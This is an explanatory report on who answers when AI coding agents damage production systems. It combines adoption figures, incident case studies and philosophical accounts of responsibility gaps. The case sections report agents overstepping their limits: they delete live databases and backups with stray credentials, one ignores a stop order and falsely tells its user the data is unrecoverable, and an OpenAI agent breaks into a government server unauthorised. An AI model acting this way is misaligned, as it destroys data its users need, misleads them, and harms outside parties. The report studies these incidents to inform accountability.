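# Assigning Accountability When AI Agents Write and Deploy Production Software

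## How does agent-written code reach production, and who has a hand in it?

A coding agent is an AI system that plans and carries out software tasks over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a code repository or a cloud account. Earlier AI tools suggested the next line to a programmer, who accepted or ignored it. A coding agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, edits the files, runs the tests and returns a finished change. With the right permissions, it can also put that change into production, the live software that customers use.

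Some of these changes take services offline, destroy data or let intruders in, and then somebody has to explain the failure and somebody has to bear the cost. The four main candidates are the company that trained the AI model, the company that sold the coding tool, the organisation that ran it, and the engineer who approved the change. Choosing among them means answering two separate questions, who compensates the victim and which arrangement gives someone able to prevent the harm a reason to do so. Compensation does not always encourage prevention, since an insurance policy may repay a victim in full without making anyone more careful.

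### How much code agents write

The broadest count of agent-written code comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the yearly report of the largest code-hosting platform. It counts pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base that need checks and approval before they are merged. Agents drafted more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). That came to 110 million in one month, about six times March's number. GitHub counted only the agents it could detect, so these figures are minimums. The 40% is a share of pull requests, not of lines of code.

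Counts based on public traces are lower. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), a commercial index, found a visible agent mark on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests. Many agents leave no mark, and much company work is in private repositories, which GitHub's totals generally include, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, conducted between May and July. They estimated that agents wrote an average of about 47% of their work code outright. The share varied widely, and only about 22% of developers left more than four fifths of their code to agents. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* covers developers at more than 500 organisations in the first quarter of 2026, and its figure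 of about 30% counts only merged code. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, which engineers then approved, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The DX and Google figures include all AI-written code, not just code written by agents.

### The nine steps of a change

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) divides the route from request to live software into nine steps, based on the documentation of four coding agents. To follow one change through these steps, suppose a company's concert ticket site sometimes charges a buyer twice, and an engineer there wants an agent to fix the fault.

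1. Task assignment. The engineer describes the fault in an issue, which is an entry in the project's list of work, and assigns it to the agent. An automation can do the same without her.
2. Plan. The agent reads the repository, the store that holds the code and its history, and works out which files to change. The engineer can read the plan and object. Some tools have a mode that blocks all edits until she approves the plan, but she has to choose that mode.
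3. Authorship. The agent edits the files, runs commands to try out the result and commits the change, that is, saves it to the repository's history. The engineer can allow risky commands one at a time or let the agent run unattended. Tools differ in whose name goes on the work. One lists the agent as author and the engineer as co-author, while another posts the agent's replies to reviewers under the engineer's own account.
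4. Pull request. The agent opens a pull request, and colleagues can now see what it proposes. A person with the right access can close it or send it back.
5. Automated checks. Machines build the software and run its tests. If a test fails, the agent can read the error message and try again. On one platform a person must by default press a button before the checks start, though someone who presses it without reading the code gets through just as well as someone who reads.
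6. Review. A colleague reads the changed lines and comments on them. Agents review too, some of them on every pull request.
7. Approval. Someone with authority marks the change as fit to merge. When that is a person, she is the approving engineer. The company can demand an approval from somebody other than the engineer who assigned the task, provided it has turned that rule on. At least two vendors now offer a setting under which an agent gives the approval.
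8. Merge. The change joins the main code base. A person can trigger this, or the platform can merge automatically once the required checks and approvals are in, perhaps after the approving engineer has moved on to other work.
9. Deployment. The company's servers start to run the new version, and ticket buyers meet it. Some organisations name people who must release each deployment, and others let a script deploy whatever has merged. An agent that holds the keys to the cloud account can deploy by itself.

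Most of these steps leave a trace, such as a commit, a review or a merge record, but these traces contain less information than they appear to. Farrag and Saber observe that an approval records that someone with authority performed an action the platform stores as approval. The record does not include what that person understood about the change.

How an organisation uses the agent determines how many of the nine steps still involve a person. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the agent only proposes changes, and a person accepts each line, fragment or set of edits before it takes effect. At level 3, the agent runs commands while a person supervises the session and approves the risky ones. At level 4, the person approves only the finished outcome, such as a pull request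 or a deployed application. At level 5, the agent starts maintenance work on its own, and people set the policies and deal with exceptions. The levels describe how a team works with the agent, so one team can use a product at level 2 while another uses the same product at level 4.

Level 3 matters for accountability because it is the first level at which an agent can act directly on connected systems. If an agent deletes a database from the command line, there is no pull request for anyone to review or approve. In web hosting, agents already routinely act directly on live systems. *Hostinger says developers now use AI for deployment* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 19,000 customers of the hosting company Hostinger have managed their hosting from AI coding tools, about 1,500 of them daily, with a combined 30,000 to 40,000 actions a day.

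Projects merge most of the agent-written changes that go through a pull request. Amplifying reports recent merge rates of 91.1% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 84.7% for OpenAI's Codex. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers the files that configure servers and cloud services, where a bad change can do a lot of damage. Projects merged 87.4% of the pull requests from undisclosed agents, compared with 78.9% of those from people. Within the same repository, though, the merge rate was 4 percentage points lower for agents than for people. The agents' higher overall rate therefore seems to come from working in projects that merge nearly everything, so it is poor evidence that their code is better.

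Estimates of how often a person looks at the code first are far apart. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Public repositories give another picture:

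- Amplifying found a human reviewer other than the author on 44% of 268 merged agent pull requests from July and August 2026, leaving out small personal projects.
- *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found some recorded review on 71% of agents' pull requests, but in 58% of those cases only agents had done the reviewing. That leaves about 30% of the total with any recorded human part in the review.
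- *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looked at 364 merged agent pull requests by hand. In 79% of them there was no sign of a reviewer asking for changes or making any.

Part of the gap arises because reviews don't always leave a record. A person can read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and merge it without comment. Another part probably comes from differences between companies and open-source projects. Practice is also changing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 34% of repositories with agent pull requests merged all of them without review in May 2025, but only 13% did by February 2026. However, the reviews counted may include some done by other agents.

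### Who controls what

The model developer is the company that trains the AI model the coding agent runs on. It controls the model's capabilities (what it can do) and dispositions (what it tends to do). Dispositions include whether the model fixes the code or deletes the test when a test fails, and whether it asks before running a command that can't be undone. The developer sets both for all its customers at once, before the ticket company writes its first instruction and without knowing anything about that company's database.

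The tool vendor sells the coding agent and decides which tools the model can call, what project material it reads, and which commands trigger a permission prompt (a pause in which a person must allow or refuse the next action). The vendor also chooses the default settings for all of these. Sometimes one company is both tool vendor and model developer, as Anthropic is with Claude Code. Other products are not tied to one model. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, describes a GitHub system called Copilot Fusion that picks a model, or a mix of models, for each step of a coding task. Several models may then contribute to a single faulty change, which makes it harder to trace the fault to one of them.

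The deploying organisation, here the ticket company, has the most control over its own systems. It chooses which tasks go to an agent. It issues the passwords and keys that determine whether the agent can reach the live database or only a test copy. It sets the rules for approval and merging, manages the backups, and decides how many changes each engineer must handle in a day. It cannot retrain the model, and it can adjust the tool only as far as the vendor allows.

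The approving engineer can accept a change, refuse it or ask for another version. As approver, she has no say over the agent's credentials or the backups, and she doesn't review actions the agent takes without a pull request.

She may or may not be the person who asked for the work. In the survey that Kerner reports, respondents considered a case in which one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. 48% held the person who requested the change accountable for how it behaves in production, and 14% named the person who approved it. The case has no obvious human approver, which may partly explain why so few chose the approver. Still, the result suggests that many engineers hold the person who started the agent accountable.

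The cloud host also has a hand in what happens. It runs the servers and carries out commands from whoever presents a valid key, and its rules on deletion and recovery can determine whether a mistake is permanent. The customer does not always pick the host. An October headline in The Information, *Why Coding Agents Are Choosing Vercel as Often as Humans Do*, describes agents selecting one such company. Outsiders contribute too, through the packages and add-on tools an agent may pull in while it works. Jha and colleagues treat this software supply chain as a separate boundary where trust can fail. The people harmed by a mistake typically had no control over any of this.

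### Accountability, responsibility, liability and blame

The public-administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, and Farrag and Saber cite this as the definition that writers on governance use. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a manager, a regulator, a court or a meeting of colleagues after an outage. Under this definition, anyone who says that the ticket company is accountable must also say to whom.

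Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves praise or criticism for what happened. Philosophers usually tie it to what the person knew and could control. Liability is a legal duty to pay for or otherwise remedy a harm, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. Blame is the criticism people direct at one another after a failure, whether or not it is deserved. In the ticket case, some of the four could easily apply without the others. The company might owe refunds for a fault that no one there could have foreseen, while colleagues blame the engineer who clicked the approval button and the tool vendor gives no explanation to anyone.

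Responsibility also means different things before and after a harm. Someone has to keep the backups, limit the credentials and read the change beforehand, and someone has to answer for any harm and pay for it afterward. These can be different parties. A company can assign an engineer to check every change and still pay for all the failures itself. A contract can make a customer pay for losses caused by a default setting that only the vendor could have changed. The second arrangement is more worrying, because the party that could have prevented the loss doesn't pay for it.

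### Kinds of harm

A bad deployment can hurt the organisation that made it, its customers, or people who have no dealings with the organisation. The deployment can cost them money, lose or expose their data, or injure them. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Who suffers | Money | Data | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deploying organisation | Ticket sales stop for a day | A faulty script erases the company's own accounts | A warehouse robot hits an employee |
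| A customer | The site charges a buyer twice | Buyers lose their stored tickets | A home heater overheats after an update |
| A stranger | A bank covers fraud on stolen card numbers | Thieves obtain the address of a guest who never signed up | A delivery vehicle strikes a pedestrian |

Courts treat these cases differently. When the deploying organisation itself suffers the loss, its main recourse is against its suppliers, and its contracts with them largely determine what it can recover. Customers also have a contract, usually with the deploying organisation alone, and its terms may cap what they can claim. A stranger has no contract and must rely on general law, such as negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take the care the law required.

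The type of harm also matters, because courts in many countries compensate physical injury far more readily than purely financial loss. Lost data is hard to classify as either property damage or financial loss. One vendor's terms, which Farrag and Saber quote, make customers who let the agent run code without review assume the risk of outages, defects, data loss and security flaws. Such a clause divides losses between the vendor and the customer, but the pedestrian and the bank never signed it.

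## What has gone wrong so far, and who was made to answer?

Most of the well-documented failures of coding agents have hurt the organisation that ran the agent, and sometimes its customers. The five main cases date from July 2025 to June 2026. PocketOS comes first, out of date order, because it involved four companies whose roles are easy to tell apart.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and the recent backups. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane,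 wrote the next day that the deletion took a single command and nine seconds.

The agent used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and had not realised that it could also delete live data, according to the summary in The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* gives a simpler account, in which PocketOS let the agent work with production-level access. The accounts differ on how deliberate the access was, but in both it came from PocketOS.

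Several checks were missing, and different companies were responsible for them. Railway's system carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation, and the token worked on live systems as well as test ones. Railway also stored the backups in the same volume as the data, so one command removed both. PocketOS had left the token where the agent could read it.

The outage lasted 30 hours and disrupted the rental firms as well as PocketOS, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents. Months of customer data seemed to be gone at first, but PocketOS eventually got its data back. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive joined the public discussion and helped with the restoration.

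Crane blamed Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and "an industry that markets AI safety faster than it ships it". Many readers blamed Crane. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists on security, partly attributed the loss to the decision to give an agent access to production. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken, and he published the list as what he called its written confession. The Verge advised caution about details that came from the chatbot. A language model will write an explanation on request, so the text is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command. The agent also can't face any consequence for what it "confessed", so the confession did not settle who was accountable.

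PocketOS and its customers bore the losses from the outage, and Railway contributed some staff time. No payment from Cursor, Anthropic or Railway appears in these accounts.

The engineer Alexey Grigorev suffered a similar loss that spring and drew the opposite conclusion. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he was using Claude Code to update a website when it began to destroy the live site, including a database with years of course material. Because of a set-up mistake on his new laptop, the automation misidentified what was real and what was safe to delete. Claude Code can be set to ask first, but Grigorev had let it make and carry out the changes from end to end. Amazon's support staff helped him recover the data. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent", and he bore the cost himself.

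Crane had a better case against his suppliers than Grigorev did, because a more careful host would have asked for confirmation or kept the backups elsewhere. Even so, both men had left an agent able to reach live data without human approval. Much of the difference in blame seems to come from who told the story first.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a coding agent along with hosting and a database for what the agent builds, so it filled the roles that Cursor and Railway had split. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application on Replit and posting about it as he went. Although he had told the agent in writing to make no further changes, it ran commands against the live database and wiped records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

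The agent had this access because Replit did not keep a separate database for development at the time. Lemkin had ordered the agent to stop, but only in the conversation, and nothing in the platform enforced the order. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data. He tried and succeeded, so the lasting loss was some days of work and a good deal of trust.

Lemkin blamed Replit, and Replit largely agreed. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, said it should never have been possible, and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit then began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Lemkin lost time, and Replit paid for the refund and the repairs.

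Masad could hardly have blamed anyone else, because Replit had chosen to leave out the separation by default, and no outside host or customer's engineer stood between the agent and the data. The change also protected every other Replit customer, which Lemkin could not have done by being more careful.

### Amazon's cloud interruption, December 2025

Amazon held even more of the roles in its own case. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change Cost Explorer, a system that shows customers what they are spending on AWS. The agent set out to "delete and recreate the environment", and service was interrupted for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. The interruption affected one of two regions in mainland China.

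In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. Amazon replied there that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval for such a change, but here they did not.

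The loss was small. Amazon says that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption and that its computing, storage and database services kept working. An unrelated AWS outage two months earlier lasted 15 hours and took many customers' applications offline.

The argument was mostly about blame. Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denies that AI was the cause. According to The Decoder, it told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. One of the newspaper's sources said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes the same source calling the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same error but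 said that an agent had made this one.

These explanations are compatible, since deleting the system took both the agent's action and the broad permissions that allowed it. But "user error" is a convenient finding for a company that sells Kiro to others, because it moves the fault from the product to its setup. It is also a weaker defence than it sounds, because somebody at Amazon gave the engineer that role, and Amazon's arrangements let one person use it without a colleague's agreement. The company has since required peer review for production access, which suggests that it also saw a fault in its own rules.

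The two sides also disagree about whether there was a second incident. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the Financial Times counted at least two outages and linked them to Amazon's AI tools Kiro and Q Developer. Amazon first said that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Both replies could be true if the event happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. Outsiders can't easily check, because AWS kept its internal report private and the newspaper relied on four unnamed people.

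Amazon was the tool vendor, the deploying organisation and the cloud host, so it had hardly anyone else to charge for the repair and paid for it itself. Some customers went without a billing tool for part of a day.

### Amazon's retail outages and the sign-off rule, March 2026

In March 2026 Amazon held a meeting about a series of outages on its shopping site and app. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had told staff in an email that the site's availability "has not been good recently". An internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" that affected large parts of the system and linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes". It said safeguards for some new uses of generative AI were not yet fully established. These details come from Financial Times reporting, which The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* summarises. Less is public than in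 the previous case about what an AI tool did or what access it had.

According to the same reporting, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change. Amazon already had code review, but an approval requirement specifically for AI output was new.

Amazon disputes much of the story. A spokesperson told Nolan that the gathering was a regular weekly operations meeting. The company says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause had nothing to do with AI. It says an engineering team made an error, which Amazon's systems let spread further than they should have. CNBC, which also saw the internal document, reported that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The deletion could mean that Amazon thought the first diagnosis was wrong, or that it found it embarrassing. In the replies Nolan quotes, Amazon addresses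 the cause of the outages but neither confirms nor denies the sign-off rule, so the evidence for the rule is the Financial Times' account of internal material.

If Amazon's explanation is right, the company lacked a limit on how far one team's mistake could spread, and a senior engineer's approval would not create one. If the briefing's first version is right, closer review might help, provided that reviewers can catch such faults. In either case, the rule would attach a senior engineer's name to code she did not write or request, making her easy to identify if it later failed.

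Amazon also bore the cost of these outages, presumably in lost sales, and the site did not work for shoppers. The company first blamed AI-assisted changes internally, then blamed an engineering team in its public account.

### The Medicare data portal, June 2026

In a different kind of failure, an OpenAI agent broke into a live Australian government website while working for OpenAI itself, rather than while preparing a change to anyone's software. OpenAI was therefore both the model developer and the deploying organisation, and the victim had no contract with OpenAI.

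The agent's task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run instructions on the portal's server through the public interface, without an account or password. It then read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

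Nobody in Australia had given the agent access to any of this. OpenAI had connected it to the internet, and it ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public products. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argued that OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the computer from the internet. The portal also had a weakness that the government agency Services Australia was responsible for fixing, but that does not excuse whoever exploits it.

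Monitoring was also missing. OpenAI's security staff documented the breach only in August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. They told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office took nine days to hear of it.

The direct loss was slight. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The larger costs came from checking, repairing and investigating. Analysts at Services Australia worked overnight, and several agencies then carried out a "rapid review". The Australian public paid for that work, and nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI reimbursed it.

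Nearly everyone blamed OpenAI, including the company itself. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He promised immediate notice of future breaches, a review of testing back to November 2025 and more monitoring during training. This is the only one of the five main cases in which a company had to explain itself in public to a forum that could question it.

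OpenAI will face no criminal penalties for the Medicare breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had said there would "obviously be legal consequences". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that by November he was calling the breach "completely unacceptable" but its direct effects minor, and that he did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

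The obstacle may be how the law defines the crime. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), gave unauthorised access to restricted data as a relevant offence. A prosecutor would have to prove intention or knowledge. An agent is not a legal person and can have neither, so the prosecutor would have to attribute one or the other to the company. That is very difficult when nobody directed or foresaw what the agent did.

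The government has accepted a recommendation to consider an offence that avoids this difficulty. It would apply when a company responsible for developing a model that does harm has failed to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. The prosecutor's case would then depend on what the company did beforehand. The government also plans a regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and expects to introduce AI legislation in parliament in 2027. Albanese did not say whether the June breach would have violated the new rules.

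### Who paid, and were they the ones blamed?

| Case | Who supplied the access | Who was blamed, and by whom | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | PocketOS, apparently without knowing its extent | Cursor, Anthropic's model and Railway, by the founder; the founder, by many readers | PocketOS and its customers, with help from Railway |
| Grigorev | Grigorev | Grigorev, by himself | Grigorev |
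| Replit | Replit, through its default set-up | Replit, by the customer and its own chief executive | The customer, partly refunded |
| AWS | Amazon | The user's set-up, by Amazon; unsupervised use of the agent, by an employee | Amazon and, slightly, its customers |
| Amazon retail | Not public | AI-assisted changes, by an internal briefing; an engineering team, by Amazon | Amazon and its shoppers |
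| Medicare portal | OpenAI gave internet access; nobody authorised entry | OpenAI, by the government and itself | Australian taxpayers |

Only Grigorev, who worked alone, took all the blame and bore all the loss. Amazon bore its own losses, but in its public statements it pointed to users and teams inside the company. OpenAI took the blame in Australia but left the victim with most of the loss. Replit came closest to answering for a customer's loss as a supplier, but its remedy was limited to a refund and a safer product. In none of these accounts did a model developer pay for damage its model caused while a customer was using it.

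Engineers who approve code changes hardly figure in these incidents. Apart from the retail outages, where the details are unclear, the agents acted directly on live systems rather than through pull requests. A sign-off rule for code changes would not have stopped the deletion at PocketOS or the breach in Australia. Tighter credentials would have stopped the deletion, and blocking internet access would have stopped the breach.

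The accounts of these incidents report no lawsuit, settlement or court judgment over the damage. The only customer payment they mention is the refund that Replit promised, though a confidential settlement or a credit on a customer's bill would leave no public trace. The only official response is Australia's, which has so far produced a review and plans for legislation. Suing would often have been unattractive. The owners recovered their data in the PocketOS, Replit and Grigorev cases, which reduced the damages they could claim. In Amazon's case, the plaintiff and defendant would have been the same company. Vendors' terms also commonly disclaim such losses. These cases therefore don't show how a judge would divide a loss between the four candidates.

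### A biased sample

Incidents become public for particular reasons that most failures probably lack. Crane and Lemkin had large audiences and wrote about their own losses. The Amazon cases came out through leaks. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed past runs, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki site, which the company confirmed only after Reuters had reported it. OpenAI has since said that the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

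A handful of cases also cannot show how often agents fail. GitHub counts the pull requests that agents draft, but nobody has a matching count of the harm that followed. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has not published the figures others would need to check that claim.

The selection probably also distorts which kinds of failure appear. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, and its owner can usually name the command that deleted it. Flawed code is harder to notice. David Loker of CodeRabbit told Nolan about a change that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's own system. His team caught it, but it would have brought down the company's database if anyone had released it. If an agent's change made a shop's tax calculation slightly wrong, the shop might find out months later and never trace the error to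 the agent.

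## Why is responsibility hard to place when many people and a machine contribute?

Within a day of the deletion, PocketOS's founder knew which company's system had carried it out and how long it took, but people still disagreed about who was to blame. More facts would probably not have ended the argument, because the two sides had different ideas of what makes someone responsible for a result that several people produced. Philosophers have worked on that question for decades, first in relation to governments and later to computers.

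### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results, and Thompson rejected the two usual answers.

Blaming the person at the top for everything ignores what she knew and could have changed. The head of a department, for example, can't control everything her subordinates do. Such blame can also end the inquiry too early. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) describes a familiar ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility" and suffers few consequences, and the search for anyone else responsible stops.

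The other answer is to blame the organisation as a whole, which has the money to compensate victims and the power to reform itself. Thompson does not object to fining organisations, but he objects to stopping there, because then the members are either all equally to blame or all excused. An engineer who had warned against giving an agent broad permissions would be treated the same as the engineer who granted them.

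Thompson's alternative is personal responsibility. A person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that her act or omission helped cause it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Most people in a large organisation can offer an excuse on one of these grounds, so assigning responsibility depends largely on which excuses are valid. Thompson (2017) reviews the common ones in *Designing Responsibility*.

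"If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true at work, and nearly always true on a team where any of six engineers can approve a change. But if it excuses one of them, it excuses all of them, and nobody is responsible.

Failing to foresee a particular mistake is a poor excuse when a competent person would have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. After agents deleted live data in 2025 and 2026, a manager who gives an agent access to such data can hardly say she never thought it might delete some.

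When people say they had no choice, they usually mean that their choices were bad. An engineer who has to clear fifty pull requests a day can't read them all carefully, but she may be able to hold back the few that touch customer data. It is fair to judge her on the options she had, and to judge whoever set the quota for leaving her so few.

Thompson admits that even after everyone has taken their due share of blame under this approach, the faults may still look far too small for the damage. For example, brief lapses by several people can destroy years of a company's records. He proposes appointing people in advance to watch how the organisation is set up and correct what is dangerous in it. If they neglect that job, everyone knows whom to blame for the neglect. Thompson acknowledges that this addresses the problem of too many hands by adding more people, though with better-defined duties.

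### Four barriers in computing

In 1996, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that keep people from coming forward to answer for harm done by computers. She returned to them as a co-author of Cooper, Laufer and colleagues' *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). Coding agents raise all four, to different degrees.

The first barrier on her list is many hands. No single person at a software company makes every decision, separate teams write separate parts, the product depends on other companies' systems, and the hardware can fail as well. Cooper and colleagues add that today's products often contain models trained elsewhere, which were also built by many people. All of this applies to a coding agent. After a sudden failure, the records often show which command ran and whose key it used. It is much harder to find out why the model issued that command,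 because the answer lies somewhere in its training. When a fault develops slowly, people may not look for a culprit at all.

The idea of "bugs" also makes responsibility hard to place. Programmers have long described errors as a natural hazard of any large system, which implies that nobody has to answer for them. This excuse sounds more plausible for machine learning, because a statistical model does have an expected error rate. Cooper and colleagues imagine a cancer detection system with a promised accuracy of 94%. Its developers can attribute any missed tumour to the remaining 6%. A tool vendor could explain a deleted database in the same way.

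The claim that agent errors are unavoidable is a weak excuse for whoever connects the agent to live data. If agents are known to run a wrong command now and then, a wrong command on the live system is predictable, which is a reason to keep backups and limit access. What counts as unavoidable also changes as tools improve. Replit's engineers separated test data from live data soon after an agent deleted live data there, so the loss was not hard to prevent, even if the agent's mistake may have been.

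The third barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps to cause the death but has no intentions. People are still tempted to blame computers. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students and found that 83% attributed decision-making or intentions to computers, while 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. The sample was small, and the study is old enough that the students were not used to computers that apologise. The AI agent's "confession", which PocketOS's founder published, suggests that the temptation has grown.

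Cooper and colleagues also describe the opposite move, in which a manufacturer blames the user, citing accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot as an example. Amazon's finding of "user error" also blames the user. That finding may be accurate, but when users are blamed for the failure of a machine they had little control over, they are in what critics of automation call a "moral crumple zone."

Nissenbaum's last barrier, ownership without liability, has probably changed least. Software companies claim strong rights over their products while their licences disclaim responsibility for what the products do. The vendor's terms quoted earlier continue this practice by having customers accept the risk of unreviewed code. The barrier remains even when everyone agrees on what caused the loss.

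### The responsibility gap

Thompson and Nissenbaum both assume that some people are usually at fault, even if they are hard to find. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with learning machines there may be no one at fault. On his account, a person is responsible for what she does only if she knows the relevant facts (the knowledge condition) and can freely choose among suitable alternatives (the control condition).

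With ordinary machines, people can use the two conditions to decide whom to hold responsible. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control of it. Someone who uses a candle in the normal way and burns down her house is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects a candle to do that.

No manual can list what a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines an office lift that adjusts itself to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted the wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Nobody had enough control over the lift to be fairly blamed. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, and he thought society would have to face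 it because giving up such machines was unrealistic.

He did not expect human supervisors to close the gap. Some machines have more information than their supervisors or act too fast for them to follow, and a machine that needed an expert to check every result would hardly be worth having. Teams that use coding agents face the same problem. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) calls code review "the primary control surface" for the quality and accountability of AI-produced code, but also reports that reviewers often lack the reasons and context behind a change. An engineer who approves a change without that context has the authority to decide but lacks the understanding. If nobody else has both, some writers call this a responsibility vacuum.

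Matthias's argument fits coding agents only in part. Unlike the lift in his example, a coding agent typically does not retrain itself on the customer's premises. Its behaviour is still hard to predict because it responds to whatever files and error messages it encounters. But even when a customer cannot control what an agent tries to do, it can limit the possible damage by restricting the agent's access. Nobody at PocketOS could have predicted that the agent would delete that volume, but they would not have needed to if its token had had narrower permissions.

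Matthias also treated moral and legal responsibility together for most of his argument. This makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is, because someone can be legally liable without being to blame.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the responsibility gap into four, and points out that bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps long before machines could learn. Suppose an agent's change makes the ticket site sell the same seats twice. There is a culpability gap if nobody involved deserves blame. There is a gap in moral accountability if the engineers can't explain, even to each other, why the code does what it does. There would be a gap in public accountability if the site belonged to a public body and citizens couldn't get an explanation from it. A gap in active responsibility exists before anything goes wrong,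 when the people who build or run the agent don't see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. A refund satisfies the buyer but doesn't help the engineer who can't explain the code. A complete log helps her explain the agent's actions, but it gives no one a reason to read it before the harm occurs.

### Is the gap real?

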